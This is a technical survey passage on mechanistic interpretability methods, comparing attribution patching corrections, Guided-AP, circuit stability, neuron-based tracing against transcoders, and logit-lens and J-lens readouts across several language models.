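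The same correction doesn't improve the estimate for $\max(0, a - 1)$, the earlier example where the slope was misleading. This function consists of two straight lines, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist, and the curvature term is 0 in both directions. The estimate stays at 0 for the move from 0 to 3 (true effect 2) and at −3 for the move back (true effect −2), and the whole error is in the remainder. SiLU and similar functions in current models are smooth, but a sharp bend partway along a patch causes much the same problem.

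### Where the curvature comes from

A neuron's activation function has a known second derivative, so a correction based on that alone would take almost no extra compute. *When Attribution Patching Lies* tested this correction on models from three families. The curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the patched neuron, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. The correction produced errors above 750 percent, which is worse than no correction.

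The likely reason is that a change in one neuron passes through many later layers, where attention, normalization and other MLPs can make the response nonlinear. A useful correction has to account for their effects.

### The Hessian-vector product

For an activation of 4,096 numbers, the Hessian has almost 17 million entries. Fortunately, the curvature term needs only the product $H\delta$, which has 4,096. Researchers can compute this Hessian-vector product (HVP) without ever building the full table:

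1. Run the model and backpropagate from $m$ to get the gradient, keeping a record of the calculation.
2. Take the dot product of the gradient and $\delta$, which gives a single number.
3. Backpropagate from that number. The result is $H\delta$.
4. Take the dot product of $H\delta$ and $\delta$, and halve it.

This takes about three times as long as a single backward pass. If the patch is large, the curvature may change along the way, and one correction can overshoot. The multi-step version divides the patch into $K$ equal steps and recalculates the gradient and curvature at the start of each:

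$$\text{estimate} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( d^\top g_k + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H_k\, d \right), \qquad d = \delta / K$$

Here $d$ is the change made in each step, and $g_k$ and $H_k$ are the gradient and Hessian at the start of step $k$.

For a smooth function, the upper limit on the error falls as $1/K^2$, while the number of backward passes, $2K$, grows linearly. More steps also help when the function has a kink. For the move from 0 to 3 above, five steps give an estimate of 1.8, close to the true 2, because three of the five start beyond the kink.

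The table shows errors for attention heads. Each figure is the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model | Task | Attribution patching | HVP | Five-step HVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Mary-and-John | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-2 small | Year completion | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Pythia 410M | Mary-and-John | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
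| Pythia 410M | Factual completion | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Factual completion | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mary-and-John | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Year completion | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual completion | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

The largest error reduction on Llama 3.1 8B was 82 percent, on Mary-and-John sentences, compared with 8 percent on factual completion. On Pythia 410M, a single correction more than doubled the error for Mary-and-John sentences because the patches were too large. Taking five steps fixed this.

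The poor results on factual completion are hard to explain. Integrated gradients should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, but it did no better there, leaving an error of 63.9 percent on Pythia 410M with ten points. Either the response bends too sharply for ten points to capture, or much of the error has some other source.

### A score for doubtful estimates

The curvature term can also serve as a warning. *When Attribution Patching Lies* defines a reliability score as the size of this term relative to the gradient estimate:

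$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H\, \delta|}{2\,|\nabla_a m \cdot \delta|}$$

Despite the name, a high score means the estimate is unreliable. In the $a^2$ example, the score is 4/4 = 1, so the correction is as large as the estimate. But the score can't detect a kink. When $a$ moves from 3 to 0 in the other example, the score is 0 even though the estimate is wrong by half the true effect.

One head in layer 4 of GPT-2 small shows how the reliability score can help. The head has the seventh-largest true effect on the Mary-and-John task, at 0.765, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. A researcher who kept only the top 20 heads would have missed it. Its reliability score was 1.32, well above the suggested threshold of 0.3. The HVP correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

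The score produces many false alarms. On Pythia 410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 percent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but it flagged 40 percent of all components, and only 36 percent of those had errors that large. The score was much more accurate for components with larger patches or larger effects.

Compute is a bigger problem. Calculating the score takes the same HVP as the correction, so anyone who has the score already has the correction. An exact patch of a single component takes only one forward pass, which is less compute than an HVP. Any saving therefore depends on computing the HVP for many components at once. The researchers describe doing this and credit it with reducing compute on the larger models to between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours per task, compared with about 25 GPU-days for integrated gradients run one head at a time. But each component's part of a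 shared HVP also includes its interactions with all the others, which don't belong in an estimate of that component alone.

### Guided-AP

If a single exact patch takes little compute, we might learn from a few of them how the other estimates are wrong. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* introduced a method for this, Guided-AP, in October 2026. It relies on two patterns in the errors. Many components' errors tend to have the same sign on a single prompt, and a component's error tends to recur across prompts for the same task.

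For a single prompt, the researchers allowed 256 exact measurements for each layer's MLP neurons:

1. Estimate every neuron's effect with attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and draw eight neurons from each.
3. Patch these 64 neurons exactly and find the error of each estimate.
4. Patch the 192 other neurons with the largest estimates.
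5. Use the exact values for all 256, and add the median error from step 3 to every remaining estimate.

Using the median keeps a few extreme errors from distorting the correction. If five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, the median is 0.03 but the mean is 0.204, and correcting by the mean would make most of the estimates worse. The sample also has to represent ordinary neurons. Calculating the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates instead increased the overall error in eight of nine settings.

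Measuring the sample uses up patches that could have gone to neurons with large estimates. The total error that Guided-AP saves is

$$H_U - E_U - C$$

where $H_U$ is the benefit of the best possible shared correction, $E_U$ is the loss from estimating that correction imperfectly, and $C$ is the error that the displaced patches would have removed. ($H_U$ has nothing to do with the Hessian.) The method therefore works when most errors have the same sign and similar sizes. If positive and negative errors balance, no shared correction can help, and the sample only wastes measurements.

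On Gemma 2 9B, Guided-AP had 17 to 26 percent less error than spending the same running time on exact patches of the largest estimates. The reductions were 11 to 24 percent on Qwen3 14B and 14 to 18 percent on Qwen3 32B. A smaller comparison on Gemma also included HVP corrections. These are the results for factual completion, with the total error as a percentage of the total true effect:

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
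|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.83% | 0.28 |
| Exact patches of the largest estimates | 1.73% | 1.29 |
| HVP on 256 neurons | 1.76% | 18.7 |
| Four-step HVP on 256 neurons | 1.76% | 131.6 |
| Guided-AP | 1.23% | 1.30 |
| Exact patches of all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 53.4 |

The four-step HVP took more than twice as long on 256 neurons as exact patching did on all 14,336. The comparison is unlikely to be biased against HVPs, because the two papers share two authors. At least for single neurons, there seems to be little reason to correct an estimate with HVPs instead of measuring the effect.

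Guided-AP's advantage is small in absolute terms, because attribution patching was already accurate to within 2 percent on these neurons. Both Guided-AP and plain verification identified the ten most important neurons almost perfectly. The best method also depends on the accuracy required. Guided-AP reduced the average error to 1 percent on Mary-and-John sentences 7.9 times faster than plain verification. On subject–verb agreement, plain verification reached the same target with 32 patches, in a third of the time Guided-AP took. On factual completion, Guided-AP missed the target.

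### Errors that recur across prompts

Guided-AP can also correct a component's average effect over many prompts. The researchers made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 calibration prompts, calculated each attention head's average error, and added it to that head's average estimate on 100 new prompts. On factual completion, this cut the error in average effects by 75 to 79 percent in Qwen3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, without any exact measurements on the new prompts. Using the 1,600 measured effects directly as averages gave 6 to 15 times as much error, because the estimates' errors carried over to new prompts better than the effects themselves did.

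A correction of this kind helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. If the average error is 0.10, a correction of 0.15 leaves an error of 0.05, but a correction of 0.25 leaves 0.15. On Mary-and-John sentences in Qwen2.5 7B, the corrections raised the error by 52 percent. The researchers suspect selection bias, because they had measured each head mainly on prompts where its estimate was large. They found no clear gain for subject–verb agreement. Where the correction did help, it would take roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as calibration used.

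The calibration data can also help choose which heads to patch on new prompts, but this requires knowing the size of each head's errors, not just their average. If a head's error alternates between +1 and −1, its average is zero and there is nothing to correct, yet the head is well worth patching. In projections for 1,000 prompts, patching the heads with the largest estimates was better than choosing heads by their past errors in 108 of 120 comparisons, and was never clearly worse.

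### Whether repeated runs find the same circuit

Even exact effects differ from prompt to prompt, so a circuit depends partly on which prompts the researchers used. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this variation in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was often about half its mean. When edge attribution patching (EAP) estimated the effect, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. More accurate estimates would remove only the variation that EAP's errors add.

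To see how this affects circuits, the researchers drew 100 new samples of prompts from each dataset, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit each time. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit. It averaged 0.56 across three tasks and three small models. Two circuits of 100 edges each would score about 0.56 if they shared 72 edges. Paraphrased prompts gave 0.80, and agreement was generally lower in the two Llama models than in GPT-2 small.

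Changing the method had a larger effect. In one Llama model, two variants of EAP produced circuits whose overlap with a typical circuit was below 0.09. This low overlap is less worrying because most of the circuits had fewer than 30 edges, so a few changes could lower the index a lot. On Mary-and-John sentences, the circuits also gave a different answer from the full model at least 69 percent of the time, and there is little reason to expect such poor circuits to agree with each other. The index also counts all edges equally, so it can hide a stable core. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, but their own average under resampling is below that.

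In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues used paraphrases to try to make circuits more consistent. For each of 100 examples, they average the gradients with respect to the model's weights over five paraphrases. They then use singular value decomposition to find the main directions these averages share within each layer. A head scores highly if it contributes heavily to those directions and the layer's gradients point the same way across examples.

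In three runs on GPT-2 small, the method's top 26 heads always included 16 of the 26 heads in the Mary-and-John circuit that had been found by hand. Varying the number of paraphrases from 2 to 15 made little difference. The runs may still have found different circuits, because two runs could each find 16 of the 26 heads and have only six of them in common. EAP and its variants ranked the known heads better overall than the new method, which tended to miss heads that act early in the circuit, such as those that detect the repeated name.

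Gradients depend on wording much more in some tasks than in others. When the task was to choose between "is" and "are", the gradients of paraphrases differed only 13 percent as much as the average gradients of different examples did. For questions about colored objects, they differed 81 percent as much. Relying on a circuit found with a single template is therefore riskier for tasks like the colored-object questions.

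### Score, flag, measure

*When Attribution Patching Lies* recommends screening all components cheaply, flagging the doubtful ones and correcting those with an HVP. Given the timings above, exact patching is usually the better last step. Combined with the evidence on shared errors and stability, this suggests the following procedure:

1. Score every component with a gradient method, on varied prompts.
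2. Flag the highest scores, the scores near the cut-off for the circuit, and any that change sign or vary widely between prompts.
3. Patch the flagged components exactly, along with a small sample drawn from the full range of scores.
4. If most errors in the sample have the same sign, add their median to the scores of the unmeasured components.
5. Repeat the search on resampled prompts and report how much the circuits overlap.

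Small errors in scores near the cut-off can change which components enter the circuit. HVP corrections hardly changed the overall ranking of heads, but on year completion in GPT-2 small, the five-step version raised the overlap with the true top five from 70 to 83 percent. The sample in step 3 matters because a component in a flat region can have zero gradient on every prompt, and step 2 would miss it.

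### Why accurate scores don't guarantee a faithful circuit

Suppose two components, $a$ and $b$, carry the same information, and the output is $a + b - ab$. When both are 1, the output is 1. Setting only one of them to 0 leaves the output at 1, so each has an exact effect of zero. Setting both to 0 reduces the output to 0. A researcher who built a circuit from these exact scores would discard both components and lose the behavior.

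The missing information is the interaction between the two components, which appears in the Hessian as an entry for the pair. A correction that treats one component at a time never uses that entry. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, so it has more than 500,000 pairs of heads, and larger groups can interact too.

The benchmark results also show that more accurate scores do not always produce more faithful circuits. GIM has the highest average circuit performance ratio in the earlier comparison, but it estimated the effects of single heads less accurately than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. These results are compatible because GIM was designed to capture joint effects. Five-step HVP scores produced better circuits than EAP and integrated gradients in five of six settings. In the sixth, Mary-and-John sentences in Gemma 2 2B, integrated gradients had a much higher performance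 ratio (3.29 compared with 2.15), and plain EAP matched the full model's behavior more closely. Researchers still need to test the finished circuit by ablating everything outside it at once, even when the individual scores are accurate.

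## Tracing the model's own neurons

Gradient scores work on any internal unit, and the model's own MLP neurons require the fewest resources to trace. They need no extra training, whereas training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can take hundreds of GPU-hours. Researchers also don't have to fit transcoders into memory beside the model, and they can trace any checkpoint as soon as they have its weights.

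A graph that includes every neuron has no reconstruction error and needs no error nodes, because an MLP's output is the sum of each neuron's activation times its fixed output vector. But Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons at each token position, and its gated neurons are almost never exactly zero, so a complete graph would need nearly all of them. If researchers drop the less important neurons, the contributions of those neurons go unexplained, much like a transcoder's errors. Neuron graphs are therefore useful only if a small share of the neurons accounts for most of the effect on the model's output.

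### Anthropic's comparison in 2025

Ameisen and colleagues compared their transcoders with the model's own neurons. They set every neuron activation below a threshold to zero and treated the remaining neurons as features. They tried a range of thresholds because stronger activations tended to be easier to interpret. CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders (PLTs) on every measure, including reconstruction error and two automated tests of interpretability. Both did much better than neurons at any threshold. The researchers still thought neurons could give useful insights with the rest of their method unchanged.

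A threshold selects neurons by how active they are, but activity was the weakest predictor of how much a feature mattered in the same paper's ablation tests. Arora and colleagues object that Anthropic left out the simplest comparison, gradient-based tracing on the neurons without a threshold.

### Subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues tested neurons on a benchmark from Marks and colleagues' work on sparse feature circuits. Each example is a pair of sentence openings that differ in number, such as "The parents", which needs "are", and "The parent", which needs "is". Two of the four sets of templates put other words between the subject and its verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the model must choose "does" although the nearest noun is plural. For each set, the test has four steps:

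1. Use 300 training pairs to estimate how much each unit affects the logit difference between the right and wrong verbs.
2. Keep the units with the highest scores as the circuit.
3. On 40 new pairs, set all the other units of that kind to their average activations and measure the logit difference.
4. Do the reverse, setting the circuit to its average and leaving the other units alone.

Step 3 gives the circuit's faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that the circuit preserves. Step 4 gives its completeness:

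$$\text{Completeness}(C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m(M \setminus C)$ is the logit difference with only the circuit ablated, and the other terms are the same as in the faithfulness formula. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, whereas for an attribution graph's completeness score, higher is better. Suppose the full model scores 4 and ablating everything gives 0. If the circuit alone scores 4 but the model still scores 2.4 without it, faithfulness is 1 and completeness is 0.6. The circuit is enough to produce the behavior, but the search missed other units that can produce most of it.

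Earlier studies treated the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the down-projection matrix, as neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, this matrix turns 14,336 neuron activations into the 4,096 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead measured the activations before the down-projection and found circuits that scored similarly but were about 100 times smaller. Each neuron writes to nearly all of the 4,096 output coordinates, so a circuit built from coordinates may need thousands of them to preserve what one neuron does. Output coordinates are also less likely than neurons to correspond to meaningful properties.

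Neuron circuits found with integrated gradients were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. With relevance patching (RelP), the modified gradient described earlier, they were about the same size. About 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token position, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Computing the RelP scores took one backward pass instead of ten.

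Neurons kept their advantage over MLP outputs in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In Llama, neurons also kept it when the researchers scored units without contrasting sentences, and when the researchers set ablated units to zero instead of the average. They also tested connections (edges), starting from the top 1,000 neurons. Keeping about a tenth of the candidate edges preserved more than 80 percent of the performance. Direct edges did better than edges that included effects through other neurons.

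### Why the two studies disagree

The studies reached different conclusions about neurons partly because they asked neurons to do different things:

| | Ameisen and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons kept | those above an activation threshold | those with the largest estimated effect on the output |
| Alternative | CLTs and PLTs | SAEs |
| Test | rebuild MLP outputs, be easy to interpret, account for influence in graphs | preserve one logit difference |
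| Text | varied | four sets of sentence templates |

The agreement test is much narrower than a test of a replacement for the MLPs, which has to supply everything the model needs on any text. In the agreement test, average activations supply everything the template sentences have in common, so the 200 neurons need to supply only whether the subject is singular or plural. Neurons could easily pass this test and still fail as a replacement for the MLPs.

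The agreement test also doesn't measure whether anyone can understand the 200 neurons. Arora and colleagues showed that neuron circuits can be small and faithful, which many researchers had doubted, but not that neurons are as readable as CLT features.

### From Dallas to Austin

To see whether neuron circuits make sense to a reader, Arora and colleagues asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a question Anthropic had already traced with features. They used the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and traced back from its five most likely next tokens. They kept neurons whose score was at least 0.5 percent of the total, apart from 12 they excluded by hand. This left 257 neurons, each with a description that a language model had written in an earlier project.

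The researchers then picked out 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | one specific to Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | one for statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | one that responds mainly to Houston |
| Texas | 2 | |
| Say a capital | 4 | one for "is" in text about state capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | one for words ending in "un" |

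The groups match those in Anthropic's feature graph, although the model and units differ. The match is less surprising because the researchers knew Anthropic's categories when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons.

Interventions provide better evidence. The team multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4, and the model's top answer changed for every group except "State". When they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capital of a different state instead. This fits a two-step process that finds the state first and then its capital. However, they chose the factor separately for each group, and results from unusually large factors are weaker evidence.

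A test on one neuron avoids some of these problems. The researchers took the highest-scoring "Say a capital" neuron, in layer 23, and varied its activation between zero and twice its normal value on 50 questions of the same kind. On most of them, this changed the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron, one of 458,752 in the model, therefore had a consistent and predictable role across the set.

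### Sparsified MLPs against transcoders

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders more directly, in the same study where they found that many transcoder features are near copies of neurons. They kept only the 50 or so most active neurons in a layer and counted each neuron as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative. A gated neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the residual stream, so its strong positive and strong negative activations respond to almost unrelated directions. The neuron also adds its output vector when its activation is positive and subtracts it when its activation is negative. Treating both cases as one unit therefore makes the neuron harder to understand.

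| Test | Better units |
|---|---|
| Rebuilding MLP outputs | transcoder features |
| Preserving the model's predictions | neurons, after a correction |
| 113 text classification tasks | neurons equal or better in all eight comparisons |
| Recognising 1,500 two-word phrases | transcoder features |
| Telling units apart by their strongest activations | about equal |
| The same, over the full range of activations | transcoder features |
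| Replacement score with 10 to 100 active units per token | Gemma Scope transcoders, then neurons |

Without the correction, the sparsified MLPs predicted poorly, and their reconstruction error was worse than if they had always output the average. Shabalin and Piotrowski fixed the predictions by training a linear map on the sparsified output, so replacing a whole layer with neurons still requires some training. Even with the map, neurons reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately than transcoders did. The researchers conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behavior.

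In one of their case studies, the transcoder added little beyond the model's own neurons, but in another it helped. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. In the transcoders for this layer, the features that mattered for addition were mostly copies of those neurons, and ablating their contributions cut accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 percent. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", however, it used three neurons in one layer that each also responded to unrelated things. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons represented "red" more cleanly than any single neuron did.

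The study examined only PLTs in depth and used only automated measures of readability. In two open CLTs, features that wrote more to later layers tended to be less like any neuron. The researchers take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful.

### How many neurons a token needs

The company Goodfire went further in two publications that autumn. In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how few neurons Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, needs. In the expert MLPs chosen for each token, the researchers kept the most active 7.8 percent of neurons and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent.

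inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models. The post fixed the rise in loss at 2.9 percent and counted the neurons each model had to keep. Within each family of ordinary, dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
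| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, still far above Goodfire's 7.8 percent. Part of the gap arises because Goodfire's count excludes its model's shared expert, which processes every token and which the researchers left untouched. With those neurons included, the model kept about 18 percent.

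For tracing, the number of neurons matters more than the share. A matrix of connections among 286,000 neurons would have about 82 billion entries for a single token, or 327 GB at 4 bytes each. There is little reason to compute all of it, since most of those neurons support predictions in general and have little to do with any one answer. Arora and colleagues narrowed the set to 257 by scoring each neuron's effect on the output, then computed edges only among the neurons they kept. The drawback, as usual with early pruning, is that a neuron with a poor score never gets any edges.

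### The case for learned features

Despite these results, one could still prefer learned features on the grounds that a small circuit is of little use if its parts have no clear meaning. Past evidence supports this objection. A 2020 study cited in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., January 2026) still described neurons with several meanings as a fundamental challenge for interpreting them. If a neuron has several roles, a label that fits on one prompt may be wrong on another.

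Goodfire disputes that this is common in modern models. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, estimates that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, the same split that Shabalin and Piotrowski used. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the change to better tools and newer models, and calls the new figures preliminary.

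According to Cammarata, many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things started by detecting one thing and came to detect related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The combination might seem arbitrary to someone who saw only the neuron after training.

Tigges and colleagues used a neuron's connections to look for its roles. They traced which earlier neurons made it fire and which later ones used its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode or had one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but some had several.

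In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a November study done under Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

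The 1 percent figure means that when a neuron fires, what it adds can usually be read as a single concept or a set of related ones. It doesn't mean that 99 percent of neurons respond to only one thing, since the John neuron responds to at least two.

A second argument for learned features is that a model may spread one fact over many neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues gave this as a reason for using transcoders, because circuits with so many neurons would be too large to study. Shone and Dunlap agree that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, but they reply that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a reader can still follow the circuit. Their reply better explains how readers can interpret the neurons than how they can study such large circuits. One transcoder feature for "red" is still easier to read than three neurons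 that each do other things.

The theoretical case for spreading is also disputed. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that models compress extra features into the residual stream but not into the neurons, because doing both would create too much interference. She adds that a method for splitting a model's weights into components produced fewer active components than there were neurons. If she is right, a transcoder with many times more features than the MLP has neurons may divide the computation more finely than the model does.

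Labelling is the most practical problem. Arora and colleagues admit that a reasonably comprehensive neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily, and their diagram of the Dallas circuit leaves out 234 of its 257 neurons. Their later pipeline, *ADAG*, groups and describes neurons automatically. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write the descriptions, then tested them in several ways:

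- A second model used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model estimated the neuron's activation on each token from the description alone. When the researchers put these estimates in place of the strong activations, they recovered 73 percent of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that could be recovered.
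- A model wrote new text from the description that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95 percent figure is the least impressive, because even a vague description can separate the passages that activate a neuron most from random ones. "American geography" would probably be enough for a neuron that responds to Colorado. The 73 percent figure comes from a stricter test, in which the description has to predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token, but it applies only to strong activations.

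Descriptions can also leave out what a neuron contributes to the answer, which is what a tracer most needs to know. The automatic description of the John neuron covers when it fires but never mentions "John", so it would be a poor label for the neuron in a circuit.

### Evidence and definitions

Experiments could settle some of these disagreements. One is whether the neurons in mixture-of-experts models are readable in themselves or only because the router, the component that assigns tokens to experts, has already sorted the text. In two such models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's sorting with a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective as before, so much of their apparent selectivity in those models came from the sorting. No one has run this test on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. inneratom-ai also plans a labelling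 study to check Cammarata's 90 percent figure.

How well a description predicts a neuron also depends on the text used to test it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues hoped that interpretability would help explain unexpected and harmful behavior. testingthewaters (2026) returns to this aim in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, in response to Goodfire. A description that predicts a neuron well on ordinary text may fail on the strange prompts where safety researchers need it most. Transcoders have the same weakness, as the scrambled request for malware showed, but their error nodes make the failure visible, while neuron labels come with no such signal when they are wrong.

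Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same data. Cammarata says his percentages depend on how many of the weak activations he counts and on what he considers one thing. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether that counts as one thing or three is partly a matter of taste. Including weaker activations can also change how neurons compare with transcoder features. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons did as well as the features when only the strongest activations counted, but did worse over the full range.

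*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five standards researchers use to judge whether a unit has a single meaning: it fires on a coherent set of inputs, detects one concept reliably, has a short description, plays one causal role, or resists division into smaller parts. The John neuron doesn't fire on a coherent set of inputs, but it arguably plays one causal role. The paper argues that a unit has a single meaning if and only if it corresponds to one causally relevant variable in the model's computation and splitting it further would not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The other standards provide evidence of a single meaning or describe properties useful to human readers.

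A neuron used as a detector needs to fire on only one kind of input, but when a researcher is tracing a single prompt, a neuron can have several triggers because its incoming edges show which one was active. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also found that how well neurons worked depended on the task. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

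## Cheaper readouts when no graph can be computed

Tracing neurons takes no extra training, but it needs gradients and a separate backward pass for each target. That can be too much computation for a model that writes thousands of tokens per answer, and some teams have only saved activations to work with. Several simpler records need little more than one ordinary run of the model. They can show what the model represented or which words it relied on, but usually not how its parts affected one another.

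### The logit lens

The logit lens, which a writer known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, treats the residual stream at an intermediate layer as if it were the final one:

$$\text{lens}(\mathbf{x}^{\ell}) = \text{softmax}\!\left(W_U\, \text{norm}(\mathbf{x}^{\ell})\right)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The result is a ranked list of the tokens the model would predict if it stopped at layer $\ell$. Researchers can save the top few tokens for each layer and position, or save the streams and apply the lens later. For Llama 3.1 8B, the streams take about half a megabyte per token at 4 bytes per number. A 10,000-token answer would need about 5 GB, compared with the 4 TB estimated earlier for an attribution graph's matrix.

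The lens assumes that a concept has the same direction in every layer, which is often wrong. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites evidence that the lens's readouts are unreliable in early layers and that the lens fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. An early layer may therefore contain useful information even when its readout is meaningless.

The tuned lens corrects for changes between layers with a linear map and an added constant for each layer, trained so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. This makes it better at predicting the output but worse at showing the steps before it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) compared lenses on a question that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers with "red" after working out, without writing it, that the planet is Mars. The tuned lens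 gave "red" from 38 percent of the way through the model. The logit lens did pick up "Mars", but before 58 percent of the way through it gave only fragments such as "vah". In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens predicted the output better only because of its added constant, which is the same for every prompt.

### The J-lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which on the same question gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". It replaces all the later layers with a single matrix:

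$$J_{\ell} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial\, \mathbf{x}^{\text{final}}_{t'}}{\partial\, \mathbf{x}^{\ell}_{t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(\mathbf{x}^{\ell}) = \text{softmax}\!\left(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_{\ell}\, \mathbf{x}^{\ell})\right)$$

The derivative measures how a small change at position $t$ of layer $\ell$ would alter the final stream at the same or a later position $t'$. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 short prompts. The top tokens are therefore those that the activation tends to make the model output, at the same position or a later one. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

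An exact calculation needs one backward pass per dimension of the stream, or 4,096 per prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, though researchers can run them in batches. *jspace-lenses*, an open replication, estimated the matrices from only 32 projections per prompt. Its file for that model holds 32 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers. Researchers need to fit the matrices only once, and Gurnee and colleagues found that even ten prompts gave a better lens than the older methods. Each reading then takes one matrix multiplication per layer. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's analysis of computing overhead, found that monitoring added almost none during generation if it tracked only a small set of words.

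There is some evidence that the directions behind these readouts affect the model's output. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the model named it. Swapping the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" one made the model answer "Rugby". On multi-step questions, ablating J-lens directions changed the output about twice as much as ablating directions from the other lenses.

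Smaller tests have given less clear results. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for facts that a 7-billion-parameter model represented but left out of its answers. The J-lens detected the fact in 25 of 29 cases and the logit lens in 21, a difference that could be due to chance. Ablating the direction that suppressed the fact restored it in 13 of 25 cases with the J-lens and 12 with the logit lens. This result doesn't support the claim in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that the older lenses are of little use for interventions. Another post, *J-Lens*, reports a failed replication on GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues studied mainly large commercial models and don't know how their findings change with model size.

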